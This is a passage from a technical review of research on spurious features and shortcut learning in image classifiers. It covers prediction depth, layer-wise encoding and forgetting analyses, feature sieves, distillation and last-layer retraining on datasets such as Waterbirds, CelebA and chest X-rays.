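Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use prediction depth as a practical measure of difficulty. They argue that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for the network than the core feature. To test this, they made Dominoes images with the core feature in the bottom half and the spurious one in the top half, and measured the difficulty of each source dataset by its mean prediction depth. Both halves matched the class in every training image. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the top half and measured accuracy on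 the bottom half. The table gives averages over four runs, with mean depths in brackets.

| Core feature | Spurious feature | Core-only accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | Vehicle, CIFAR-10 (6.8) | 99.0 |
| Clothing, Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | Digit, MNIST (2.2) | 50.8 |
| Japanese character, KMNIST (5.0) | Vehicle, CIFAR-10 (6.8) | 98.3 |
| Japanese character, KMNIST (5.0) | Digit, MNIST (2.2) | 50.5 |
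| Digit, MNIST (2.2) | Vehicle, CIFAR-10 (6.8) | 99.5 |
| Digit, MNIST (2.2) | Character with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8 |

With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The network did not use the spurious half when it was harder than the core half, and relied on it almost completely when it was clearly easier. In the last row, the two depths differ by only about one layer, and the accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points. Networks with different random starting weights used different features, so a small difference in depth does not reliably predict which feature a network will use.

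The table also shows the method's main limit: depth helps predict which feature a network will use, but not which one it should use. The MNIST digit has a depth of 2.2 whether the experimenters label it core or spurious, and in both roles the network relies on it more than on clothing, characters or vehicles.

In most real datasets the spurious feature is also less reliable than the core one, so ease and reliability pull in opposite directions. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the spurious feature to dominate early training:

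βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

Here βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of training images that follow the correlation. When 95% of images follow it, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core one. At 75%, it has to be more than twice as strong. The proof uses a simplified model of the data and an approximation in which training barely changes the network's internal features, so these figures are only illustrative for a real ResNet.

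As expected, Fazla and Hashemi found that in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, the class scores for landbirds on land levelled off much sooner from the background alone than from the bird alone. They conclude that the usual difficulty scores, which depend on an image's training loss, mostly reflect the background. Prediction depth probably has the same weakness, since the prediction for a rare landbird on land could settle as early as the prediction for a common one.

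### Early peaks in the depth plot

Murali and colleagues propose plotting the layer at which the prediction for each training image settles, and looking for a peak in the first layers. If the task should be hard, such a peak suggests that the network may be relying on a spurious feature. They first tested this on KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes, by adding a white patch whose position indicated the class. The patch lowered the mean depth in a VGG16 from 5.25 to 1.06. The network trained with patches classified only about 8% of unpatched characters correctly, compared with about 98% for a network trained without them.

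Photographs showed a similar but weaker pattern. In one training set, 90% of the images showed cows on grass or birds on water. A ResNet-18 trained on it had a peak in prediction depths at layer 1 and scored 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds swapped. When the training set had equal numbers of each animal on each background, the depths moved towards later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%. This is better evidence than the peak alone because it shows how the depths changed when the correlation was removed.

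The chest X-ray experiments used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network common in medical imaging. In two datasets, one for Covid-19 and one for pneumonia, most or all of the healthy images came from different sources than the diseased ones. The plots of prediction depth for both datasets had a high peak within the first four layers, and heatmaps at layer 4 highlighted areas outside the lungs. Both diseases are hard even for people to recognise, so a network that needs only four layers has probably learned to tell the sources apart.

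A third dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contained a naturally occurring spurious feature, the chest drain. Doctors use drains to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, so many X-rays of patients with the condition already show one. After one pass through the training data, the depth plot had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two hardly changed afterwards, while the peak at layer 88 grew as the network learned harder images. In the other datasets with known spurious features, the early peak was visible by the second pass. These early peaks were a sign of spurious features that accuracy on held-out images from the same source would not have revealed.

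Murali and colleagues then compared diseased patients with and without drains against the same healthy patients. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random diseased patient higher than a random healthy one, was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.74 for those without. This gap is consistent with the model relying on drains, but the two groups of patients may also differ in how visible their disease is. Another neural network produced the drain labels, which adds some error. Removing the drains from the images and retesting the model would be a more direct test.

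This kind of warning may not require looking inside the network. Murali and colleagues also trained a set of linear classifiers on four of the small-image datasets and on the patched version of KMNIST, and measured how uncertain the classifiers' predictions were. Ranking the datasets by this uncertainty gave the same order of difficulty as prediction depth did, with patched KMNIST again the easiest. The useful signal seems to be that a task has become too easy, and prediction depth is one way to measure this.

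### Usable information

Murali and colleagues explain their results with usable information, which measures how much a particular type of model can learn about the label from the image. Ordinary mutual information does not account for the model's limits. Encrypting every photograph in a dataset would preserve the information about its class, but a convolutional network could use almost none of it.

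For one image x with label y, the usable information is

log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | no image)

where the first probability comes from a model trained with the images and the second from a model trained without them. Suppose two classes are equally common, so the model without images gives each a probability of 0.5. If the other model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the image provides 0.93 bits of usable information. At a probability of 0.6, it provides only 0.26 bits.

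An easy spurious feature raises this quantity because the model can predict the label with less computation. The table compares two datasets with and without the spurious feature. A value closer to zero in the last column means more usable information.

| Dataset | Mean depth | Average log-probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, all diseased patients with drains | 53.4 | −0.117 |
| NIH, no diseased patients with drains | 75.3 | −0.232 |
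| KMNIST with patch | 1.06 | −0.002 |
| KMNIST without patch | 5.25 | −0.059 |

Murali and colleagues also offer a proof that a large enough gap in depth implies a difference in usable information. Suppose most images settle by layer L when the spurious feature is present and after layer K when it is absent, in a network of N layers. Each layer adds between τ and ε to the usable information, ψ is the share of exceptions, and M is the negative logarithm of the rarest class's frequency. The bounds in the proof give the result if

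(K − L)τ ≥ (N − K)ε + ψM

This is stricter than the conditions they list, so we can conclude little about small gaps from the proof. Usable information doesn't separate core from spurious features either, because an easy core feature raises it just as an easy spurious one does. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* applies it to single features instead of whole images, measuring how much computation a network needs to extract each of 10,000 features found in the penultimate representation of an ImageNet model.

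### Training against the early layers

If harmful features are available early, a training method could look for them there. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, attach a small auxiliary classifier to an intermediate layer and alternate between two steps. In the first, the main network trains as usual and the auxiliary classifier learns to predict the class from that layer's output. Its errors don't affect the main network's weights, so it can use only features that are already there. In the second step, which comes every 30 to 70 batches of images, they freeze the auxiliary classifier and adjust the layers below it to reduce

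−(1/n) Σⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability the auxiliary classifier gives to class j, and n is the number of classes. This loss is lowest when all the classes are equally probable, so the early layers learn to erase whatever the auxiliary classifier was using.

On Dominoes images of digits and vehicles, linear probes on a normally trained ResNet-50 could partly decode the vehicle, the core feature, in earlier layers but not in later ones. The sieve suppressed the digit and made the vehicle easier to decode in the later layers, but accuracy with the digit randomised rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%. On a version of Colored MNIST with only the digits 0 and 1, the sieve raised accuracy with randomised colours from 57.0% to 99.5%. Erasing the easy feature may not be enough if the remaining one is hard to learn.

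The sieve did better on photographs. On CelebA images that contradict the link between hair colour and gender, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 88.0%. Tiwari and Shenoy trained without gender labels, but they needed them for the validation images because they chose the settings by accuracy averaged over the groups. On a dataset of human activities with misleading backgrounds, they used no counterexamples, and accuracy still rose from 35.3% to 65.8%.

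The best position for the auxiliary classifier was after stage 1 for a set of animal photographs, stage 2 for CelebA and stage 3 for a subset of ImageNet, so there was no single depth at which to look for spurious features. Tiwari and Shenoy warn that the simple feature may be the best one available, so they use validation accuracy to choose how much to erase.

In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) use linear classifiers on early layers to find images that need more weight in training. They trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds for one pass through the data and fitted a linear classifier to each layer. The early classifiers misclassified nearly all the minority images, such as landbirds on water, while the final layer made far fewer of these errors. Recognising a bird against a misleading background evidently took most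 of the network, even though information about the background was available early.

Mistakes by early classifiers are a rough signal, because only about 10% to 20% of the misclassified images belonged to the worst groups. In Waterbirds, where 240 training images contradict the correlation, catching them all at that rate would mean flagging 1,200 to 2,400 of the 4,795 images. The early classifiers were more confident when they got minority images wrong, so Tiwari and colleagues give each misclassified image the weight

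exp(β mᵅ)

where m is the gap between the two highest class probabilities, and α and β are settings. If α = 1 and β = 4, a mistake with a gap of 0.9 gets a weight of about 37 and one with a gap of 0.1 a weight of 1.5. Correctly classified images keep a weight of 1.

They use the weights in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The table lists worst-group accuracies in per cent.

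| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Student, standard training | 33.8 | 44.1 |
| Student, plain imitation of the teacher | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| Student, imitation with early-readout weights | 89.8 | 89.6 |
| Teacher | 91.4 | 90.0 |

The weights added about five points on each dataset, and the earliest layers gave the largest gains. But most of the improvement over standard training came from the teacher, which had learned from group labels.

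### Spurious features that appear late

An early peak shows that an easy feature is enough to predict the class, but this is also true of many legitimate tasks. For example, a network that sorts red from green apples should settle early, because colour is the core feature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that some detection tools therefore rely on people who know the subject to judge which features are spurious.

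A network with no early peak in prediction depth may still rely on spurious features. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, used changes in prediction depth to locate added spurious features in medical imaging networks. Visually complex features appeared at different depths from simple ones, and this depth correlated with how much the network relied on them.

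In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tested the early layers more directly. They added one of three cues to chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and trained a ResNet-18 to detect pneumothorax. They then fitted a linear probe at each depth and compared its confidence with that of a probe on a network trained on clean images. The last two columns give the share of diseased patients detected when the image follows the correlation between cue and disease, minus the share detected when the image contradicts it. A difference of 1 means that the cue determines the prediction in every case.

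| Added cue | Where the probes became much too confident | Difference, cue always matches | Difference, cue matches 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise over the whole image | Earliest layers | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Small square in a fixed place | Later layers | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Small square in a random place | Later layers | 0.99 | 0.20 |

For the network trained on clean images, the difference was 0.13 or less. When the cue always matched the diagnosis, the squares did as much harm as the noise, but a check of the earliest layers would have missed them. At the weaker correlation, the randomly placed square did less harm, as would be expected if networks tend to rely on easier cues. Hospital labels and treatment devices resemble the squares more than the noise. Tsoy and Konstantinov measure depth by how much each part of a network reduces accuracy, and they also find that shortcut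 learning is spread over the whole network.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh therefore correct the student at several depths. They train a teacher on a fifth of the data, without the added cue, and make the student's probes match the teacher's at each of these depths and at the output. When the cue always matched the diagnosis, the difference fell to 0.38 for noise, 0.08 for the fixed square and 0.04 for the moving one. Users of the method don't need to know at which layer the cue appears, but they do need a set of images without it.

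## Training some layers on clean data and others on biased data

Tsoy and Konstantinov measure how much accuracy a network loses because a particular part learned from skewed data. They combine parts trained on clean data with parts trained on skewed data and compare the error rates on clean test images. Linear probes and prediction depth examine a network after training, so they do not measure this loss.

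### Two ways to divide the extra error

The simplest version splits the network into the classification head and the extractor, which is everything below the head. Each part can learn from clean or biased data, which gives four combinations. The table gives their error rates in per cent for a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds.

| | Head trained on clean data | Head trained on skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor trained on clean data | 2.1 | 2.2 |
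| Extractor trained on skewed data | 7.4 | 18.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov report the results for the two mixed networks as shares of the extra error. The approximate rates of 2.2% and 7.4% are calculated from those shares.

Write E(c, s) for the error rate of a network with a clean extractor and a skewed head, meaning that the extractor learned from clean data and the head from skewed data. The extra error due to the skew is E(s, s) − E(c, c), or 16.1 percentage points. Subtracting and adding E(c, s) splits it into two terms:

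E(s, s) − E(c, c) = [E(s, s) − E(c, s)] + [E(c, s) − E(c, c)]

In the first bracket, both heads were trained on skewed data and only the extractors differ. This term, 16.0 points here, is the extractor's "spurious feature encoding", the harm from building a skewed head on a skewed extractor instead of a clean one. In the second bracket, both extractors are clean and only the heads differ. This term is the head's "core feature underutilization", and it is only 0.1 points.

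Subtracting and adding E(s, c) instead gives a different split:

E(s, s) − E(c, c) = [E(s, s) − E(s, c)] + [E(s, c) − E(c, c)]

The last bracket is the extractor's "core feature forgetting", the 5.3 points of extra error that remain even when the head learns from clean data. The bracket before it is the head's "spurious feature amplification", the 10.8 points of error that training the head on clean data avoids.

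The extractor accounts for almost all of the extra error in one split and a third of it in the other. Both splits are correct, and they differ because most of the harm occurs only when both parts are skewed. If each mixed network had an error rate of 2.1%, the extractor would account for all the harm in the first split and the head would account for all of it in the second. The real figures are about two-thirds of the way to that extreme.

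The same definitions work for any set of blocks R, where A is the rest of the network:

encoding(R) = E(all skewed) − E(R clean, A skewed)

forgetting(R) = E(R skewed, A clean) − E(all clean)

Both quantities are differences in error rates. Despite their names, they do not directly measure what information a representation contains.

### Training the networks side by side

Training a network on skewed data, freezing the extractor and fitting a new head on clean data produces a mixed network. This may be a good repair, but it is a poor way to measure the effect of the skew, because the new head differs from the old one in more than its data. The new head learns from finished features instead of adapting while they form, and it may get a different number of training steps or a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Deep networks are sensitive to such details,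 so the comparison would mix their effects with the effect of the skew.

Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore train two networks at once. To combine a clean extractor with a skewed head, they proceed as follows:

1. Give two networks, the anchor and the mixed network, identical starting weights.
2. Draw a batch of clean images and make a skewed version of the same batch, for example by changing the backgrounds.
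3. Update the anchor on the clean batch and the mixed network on the skewed batch.
4. Copy the anchor's extractor into the mixed network, overwriting whatever its extractor learned from the skewed batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

The mixed network's extractor thus learns only from clean images and its head only from skewed ones. Both parts train for the same number of steps with the same settings, and the head adapts to the extractor throughout training. Swapping "clean" and "skewed" gives the opposite combination, and copying other blocks in step 4 gives all the other mixtures.

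The method needs a clean counterpart for the skewed training data, so it suits constructed datasets better than hospital scans. The experiments used three:

| Dataset | Clean data | Fully skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with a watermark | Random handwritten digit in the upper-left corner | Digit matches the class |
| Waterbirds | Random background | Background matches the type of bird |
| CelebA | Hair colour and gender balanced | Blond women and non-blond men only |

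In the skewed training sets, fully skewed images replace 15 of every 16 clean images (the "rare" skew) or 127 of every 128 (the "common" skew). The remaining images have random backgrounds, some of which match the bird by chance, so in Waterbirds the background agrees with the class in about 96.9% of images under the rare skew and 99.6% under the common skew. Even the rare skew is slightly stronger than the 95% correlation in the original dataset.

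The error rates are averages over the whole clean test set, so they show less of the harm than worst-group accuracy would. About half of the Waterbirds test images have a misleading background. If all 16.1 points of extra error come from that half, the error rate there rises by about 32 points.

Tsoy and Konstantinov compared two older convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, with the newer ConvNeXt-T and a small vision transformer, DeiT-Ti. They divided each network into six blocks, from the first convolution (block 0) to the classification head (block 5). Blocks 1 to 4 are the four convolutional stages in ResNet-18 and four equal parts of the transformer in DeiT-Ti. They repeated each experiment five times, with two optimisers (rules for updating the weights), SGD and AdamW. Unless stated otherwise, the networks below started from ImageNet weights and were trained with AdamW on the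 common skew, using the stronger of two watermarks for CIFAR-10.

### Single blocks

If one block caused all of the extra error, training only that block on clean data should remove the error, or training only that block on skewed data should produce it. The table shows both results for ResNet-18 as percentages of the extra error.

| Test | Block 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Head | Sum |
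|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one clean block (encoding) | 2.4 | 9.8 | 16.9 | 46.1 | 66.0 | 2.7 | 143.9 |
| CIFAR-10, one skewed block (forgetting) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Waterbirds, one clean block (encoding) | 6.7 | 12.4 | 24.8 | 40.7 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 103.0 |
| Waterbirds, one skewed block (forgetting) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 23.7 |
| CelebA, one clean block (encoding) | 0.7 | −1.4 | 0.7 | −11.7 | 12.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
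| CelebA, one skewed block (forgetting) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 23.8 | −0.1 | 27.0 |

No block reaches 100% in this or the other three architectures. The sums also show that the blocks' effects are not additive. On CIFAR-10, a clean stage 3 or stage 4 alone prevents much of the harm, so the encoding figures overlap and sum to more than 100%. One skewed block does little damage because the five clean blocks around it can compensate. On CelebA, no single clean block helps much.

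In Tsoy and Konstantinov's CIFAR-10 experiment, the shortcut is spread unevenly across more than one block. Stage 4 of the ResNet-18 alone accounts for 66.0% of the extra error in the encoding test, and block 3 of ConvNeXt-T for 76.4%, while the first two blocks of either network account for 10% or less. These results are hard to reconcile with their statement that no block contributes much more than the others.

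Training a block on clean data can increase the error rate. When only block 4 of a VGG-11 was trained on clean CelebA data, the error rate rose from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that this block was poorly suited to carrying the spurious feature, so the blocks around it mixed core and spurious features and damaged the core ones. Whatever the cause, a block's contribution depends on the rest of the network.

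### Encoding and forgetting by depth

To account for these interactions, the main experiments change several blocks together. They can be pictured as switching the blocks of a fully skewed network to clean data one at a time, from the input up for encoding and from the head down for forgetting. Each block's share is the drop in error when it is switched.

Let Fₖ be the error rate when the first k blocks are clean and the rest skewed, and Bₖ the error rate when the first k blocks are skewed and the rest clean. With six blocks numbered 0 to 5, the shares for block k are

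encoding share = (Fₖ − Fₖ₊₁) / (F₀ − F₆)

forgetting share = (Bₖ₊₁ − Bₖ) / (B₆ − B₀)

Both ratios have the same denominator, the extra error. The next table converts the published shares for ResNet-18 on Waterbirds into approximate error rates in per cent.

| Number of clean blocks | Switching from the input upwards | Switching from the head downwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
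| 2 | 15.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The error falls gradually as more layers are trained on clean data from the input upwards, and it reaches the clean level only once stage 4 is included. If the clean layers are added from the head downwards instead, two blocks are enough to remove almost all of the extra error.

The encoding shares for all four architectures, in per cent, are as follows.

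| Dataset | Network | Blocks 0 and 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 12.9 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 72.3 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt-T | 4.9 | 24.6 | 67.6 | 3.3 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeiT-Ti | 41.4 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Waterbirds | VGG-11 | 14.3 | 18.9 | 51.6 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
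| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt-T | 9.8 | 15.0 | 62.4 | 13.0 | 0.2 |
| Waterbirds | DeiT-Ti | 20.3 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | −2.5 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| CelebA | VGG-11 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 27.7 | 60.0 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | ConvNeXt-T | 2.3 | 3.0 | 18.1 | 59.4 | 17.5 |
| CelebA | DeiT-Ti | 7.1 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 58.9 | 7.2 |

Forgetting is so concentrated near the output that the first four blocks fit into one column.

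| Dataset | Network | Blocks 0 to 3 | Block 4 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4.9 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 3.0 | 21.7 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt-T | 6.1 | 13.5 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeiT-Ti | 8.8 | 11.0 | 80.6 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | 4.7 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Waterbirds | VGG-11 | 3.1 | 29.8 | 67.3 |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt-T | 3.8 | 16.6 | 79.8 |
| Waterbirds | DeiT-Ti | 8.7 | 23.0 | 68.6 |
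| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 4.2 | 15.9 | 80.2 |
| CelebA | VGG-11 | 7.0 | 26.5 | 66.9 |
| CelebA | ConvNeXt-T | 1.7 | 10.7 | 87.9 |
| CelebA | DeiT-Ti | 4.7 | 10.9 | 84.7 |

### Do shallow layers encode and deep layers forget?

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mainly encode spurious features and deeper layers mainly forget core ones. The claim about shallow layers is true only in the sense that encoding happens earlier than forgetting. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the average position, weighted by the shares, is block 2.7 for encoding and block 4.6 for forgetting. But in the three convolutional networks, blocks 3 and 4 together account for 61% to 88% of encoding, depending on the dataset. Most of the encoding clearly happens early only in the transformer on watermarked images, where the first three blocks account for 81%.

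"Forgetting" is a misleading name for what the head does, because a head has no core features of its own to lose. Training it on skewed data gives large weights to numbers that respond to the background, while training it on clean data gives more weight to those that respond to the bird. By the formula above, the head's forgetting share is B₆ − B₅ divided by the extra error. Since B₆ is E(s, s) and B₅ is E(s, c), this is the amplification term from the two-part split. The extractor's own forgetting is what remains after the head's share, and it accounts for 12% to 33% of the extra error.

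Even that remainder may not reflect a complete loss of information, because a head trained on clean data is a linear probe and misses features encoded nonlinearly. It may also miss a weak feature if it trains for too few steps.

The experiments show that later layers can bring back reliance on a spurious feature. When the first four blocks of a ResNet-18 are trained on clean data and only stage 4 and the head are trained on skewed data, the network has 16% of the extra error on CIFAR-10, 36% on Waterbirds and 71% on CelebA. On CelebA, the figure is at least 60% in all four architectures. Gender evidently remains available in the earlier layers' representations even when those layers are trained on clean data, and training the last blocks on skewed data is enough to make the network rely on it.

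The reverse combination is much less harmful. When stage 4 and the head are trained on clean data and all earlier layers on biased data, ResNet-18 has only 4% to 5% of the extra error on each dataset. The first four blocks therefore provide nearly everything a clean stage 4 needs to recognise the core feature, even when they are trained on biased data. Stage 4 can build good features or shortcut features from their output, depending on its own training data.

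Training the head on skewed data usually does little harm if the extractor was trained on clean data. The error rates of ResNet-18 on fully skewed CIFAR-10 images, shown in the table, suggest why. The watermark always matches the class in these images, so a network that relies on it should make almost no mistakes.

| Parts trained on skewed data | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| Head | 4.2 |
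| Stage 4 and head | 1.3 |
| Stages 3 and 4 and head | 0.4 |
| Whole network | 0.3 |

The skewed head gained nothing from the watermark digit, although using it would have helped. The clean extractor had apparently removed the digit from the penultimate representation or left it too weak for the head to learn to use. When stage 4 was also trained on skewed data, the network used the digit well, so it must still have been present in the output of stage 3. The skewed head was harmless except in ConvNeXt-T on CelebA, where it restored 17.5% of the extra error.

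Tsoy and Konstantinov also describe a sequence in which the network encodes spurious features and then forgets core features because the spurious ones already predict the label. Their experiments compare blocks after training, so they support an order across layers, but not an order over the course of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) offers some theoretical support for this kind of competition during training, though in a model much simpler than a ResNet. It analyses a two-layer network whose core feature depends on a combination of two inputs, while a linear classifier can detect the spurious feature. The spurious feature competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it, and the proof shows that it always dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible.

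### What changes the pattern

How deep a spurious feature is encoded depends mostly on the feature and the architecture. Convolutional networks encode the watermark earlier than gender, and the transformer encodes it earlier still. A transformer can compare distant parts of an image from its first block, which might explain the difference, but the experiments did not test this. In *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, an earlier study of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the rule for adding a patch also matters. The patch affected deeper layers more when it appeared on every image of a class or on only one class.

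Tsoy and Konstantinov give inconsistent figures for how much of the variance these factors explain. In their introduction, dataset and architecture explain 87.0% of the variance in encoding shares, and the frequency of the skew and the optimiser explain 62.3% of the variance in forgetting shares. In their results section, the figures are 83.8% and 57.0%. Separately, dataset explains 45.7% and architecture 26.3% for encoding, while frequency explains 21.0% and optimiser 33.5% for forgetting. These are compatible with either pair of totals, because two factors together can explain more than the sum of their separate contributions. The figures in the results section are probably safer to use, since they accompany the detailed analysis, but the conclusion is the same either way.

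In DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, the head's share of the extra error rises from 63.7% with the rare skew to 80.6% with the common one. The extractor also forgets more with the common skew. Its part of the extra error grows from about 1.9 to 2.7 points, but its share falls because the total rises from 5.2 to 14.1 points. With SGD instead of AdamW, the head's share is higher at both frequencies, at 71.6% and 84.5%.

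Starting from ImageNet weights hides some of the damage that skewed data can do to early layers. The table compares the two starting points for ResNet-18 on Waterbirds. The last three columns show the extra error, divided by forgetting share, in percentage points.

| Starting weights | Clean error (%) | Skewed error (%) | Blocks 0 to 3 | Stage 4 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.1 | 18.2 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
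| Random | 7.1 | 36.7 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 19.4 |

Without ImageNet weights, the extractor's forgetting roughly doubles, and most of it occurs before stage 4. Tsoy and Konstantinov say forgetting generally moves to later layers in networks trained from scratch, but on Waterbirds it moves to earlier layers in both ResNet-18 and VGG-11. The optimiser is the most important factor for forgetting in fine-tuned networks but explains only 2.1% of the variance in networks trained from scratch. Single-block results are also less reliable for networks trained from scratch, because training failed in 227 of 2,640 mixed networks, compared with 7 of 3,840 fine-tuned ones, and the averages exclude these failures.

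### Changing how individual blocks learn

If some blocks do more harm than others, it might help to train those blocks differently. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned networks trained on skewed data, one block at a time, using 400 images, 100 from each group. In a ResNet-50, the head was the best block to tune for both Waterbirds and CelebA. Tuning that block alone gave 89.9% on Waterbirds and 86.2% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 82.2% for tuning the whole network. These are presumably worst-group accuracies, because the networks scored 31.7% and 27.8% before tuning, well below chance.

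The best block to tune may not be the one that caused the problem. Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one part of a smaller ResNet and then tuned each part in turn. When the noise was in the head, tuning the last convolutional block restored accuracy to 92.0%, and tuning the head restored it to 91.8%. When the noise was in the last convolutional block, tuning the head gave only 62.0% accuracy. So when a new head works well, the extractor must still provide useful features, but changing the extractor might have worked too.

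They also tried an automatic method that gives each layer a higher learning rate when its gradient is large relative to its weights. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this method had the same average accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning, though it did better on several other kinds of data.

Tsoy and Konstantinov tested whether their shares can predict which blocks to adjust. They retrained ResNet-18, VGG-11 and DeiT-Ti on skewed data with different settings for one block or two neighbouring blocks. They multiplied or divided the learning rate by 3, or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) by 10. In a separate test, they trained the whole network briefly and then froze all but one block. They measured how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered and fitted a regression with terms for encoding, forgetting, their squares and their product. The regression also allowed the first and last blocks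 to have their own effects.

| Change | Variance explained (R²) | F-statistic for the five encoding and forgetting terms |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 0.36 | 5.04 |
| Lower learning rate | 0.54 | 8.76 |
| Higher weight decay | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Lower weight decay | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| All blocks frozen except one | 0.32 | 4.07 |

The F-statistic tests whether the five terms improve the fit by more than chance would. At the 5% significance level, they do for the learning rate and for freezing, but not for weight decay. This is a modest success, because Tsoy and Konstantinov evaluated the regressions on the same 99 results (54 for freezing) they used to fit them, which come from nine combinations of network and dataset. A test on a new dataset would be more convincing.

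The fitted effects are also small. Block 3 of VGG-11 has the largest encoding share in the tables, 72.3% on CIFAR-10. According to the regression, dividing its learning rate by 3 would recover about 6% of the lost accuracy, and multiplying it by 3 would lose another 14%. The head of the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds has 67.0% of the forgetting, but the predicted effect of either change there is about 2% or less. Adjusting the head's learning rate therefore cannot replace training it on clean data.

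Studies that change the learning rate of the whole network have reached conflicting conclusions. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) found that convolutional networks were less likely to rely entirely on shortcuts at lower learning rates. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links robustness to high learning rates. The regression may explain the conflict. A lower rate tends to help in blocks with a high encoding share and to hurt in convolutional blocks with a high forgetting share, so lowering it throughout the network could help or hurt overall.

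Boland and colleagues train a network to match a clean teacher at several depths, which has worked better than these changes in settings. On photographs of skin lesions where added noise always matched the diagnosis, their method cut the gap in detection rates between images that followed the correlation and images that contradicted it from 1.00 to 0.07. Even a network trained without the noise had a gap of 0.41.

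## What retraining the last layer recovers

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment on Waterbirds, training only the head on clean data cut a skewed network's error rate from 18.2% to 7.4%. Last-layer retraining is a cheaper version of the same repair. It takes a network that has finished training and replaces only the head. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It has six steps:

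1. Train a network in the standard way on all the training images, without using group labels.
2. Discard the classification head and freeze everything below it.
3. Take a set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. To do this, keep every image from the smallest group and draw a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
4. Run these images through the frozen network, store their penultimate representations, and rescale each number to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
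5. Fit a new linear head to the stored representations.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times with different random samples, and average the weights of the ten heads.

For two classes, step 5 is a logistic regression. If rᵢ is the rescaled representation of image i and yᵢ is its label, written as +1 or −1, the new head minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · rᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first sum is large when the head's predictions are wrong or low-confidence. The second, a penalty, pushes many weights to exactly zero. This matters because the balanced Waterbirds set has only about 500 images, while a ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers for each. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 86.0% instead of 88.3% on CelebA.

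The table shows test accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-50. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed along with Waterbirds, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst.

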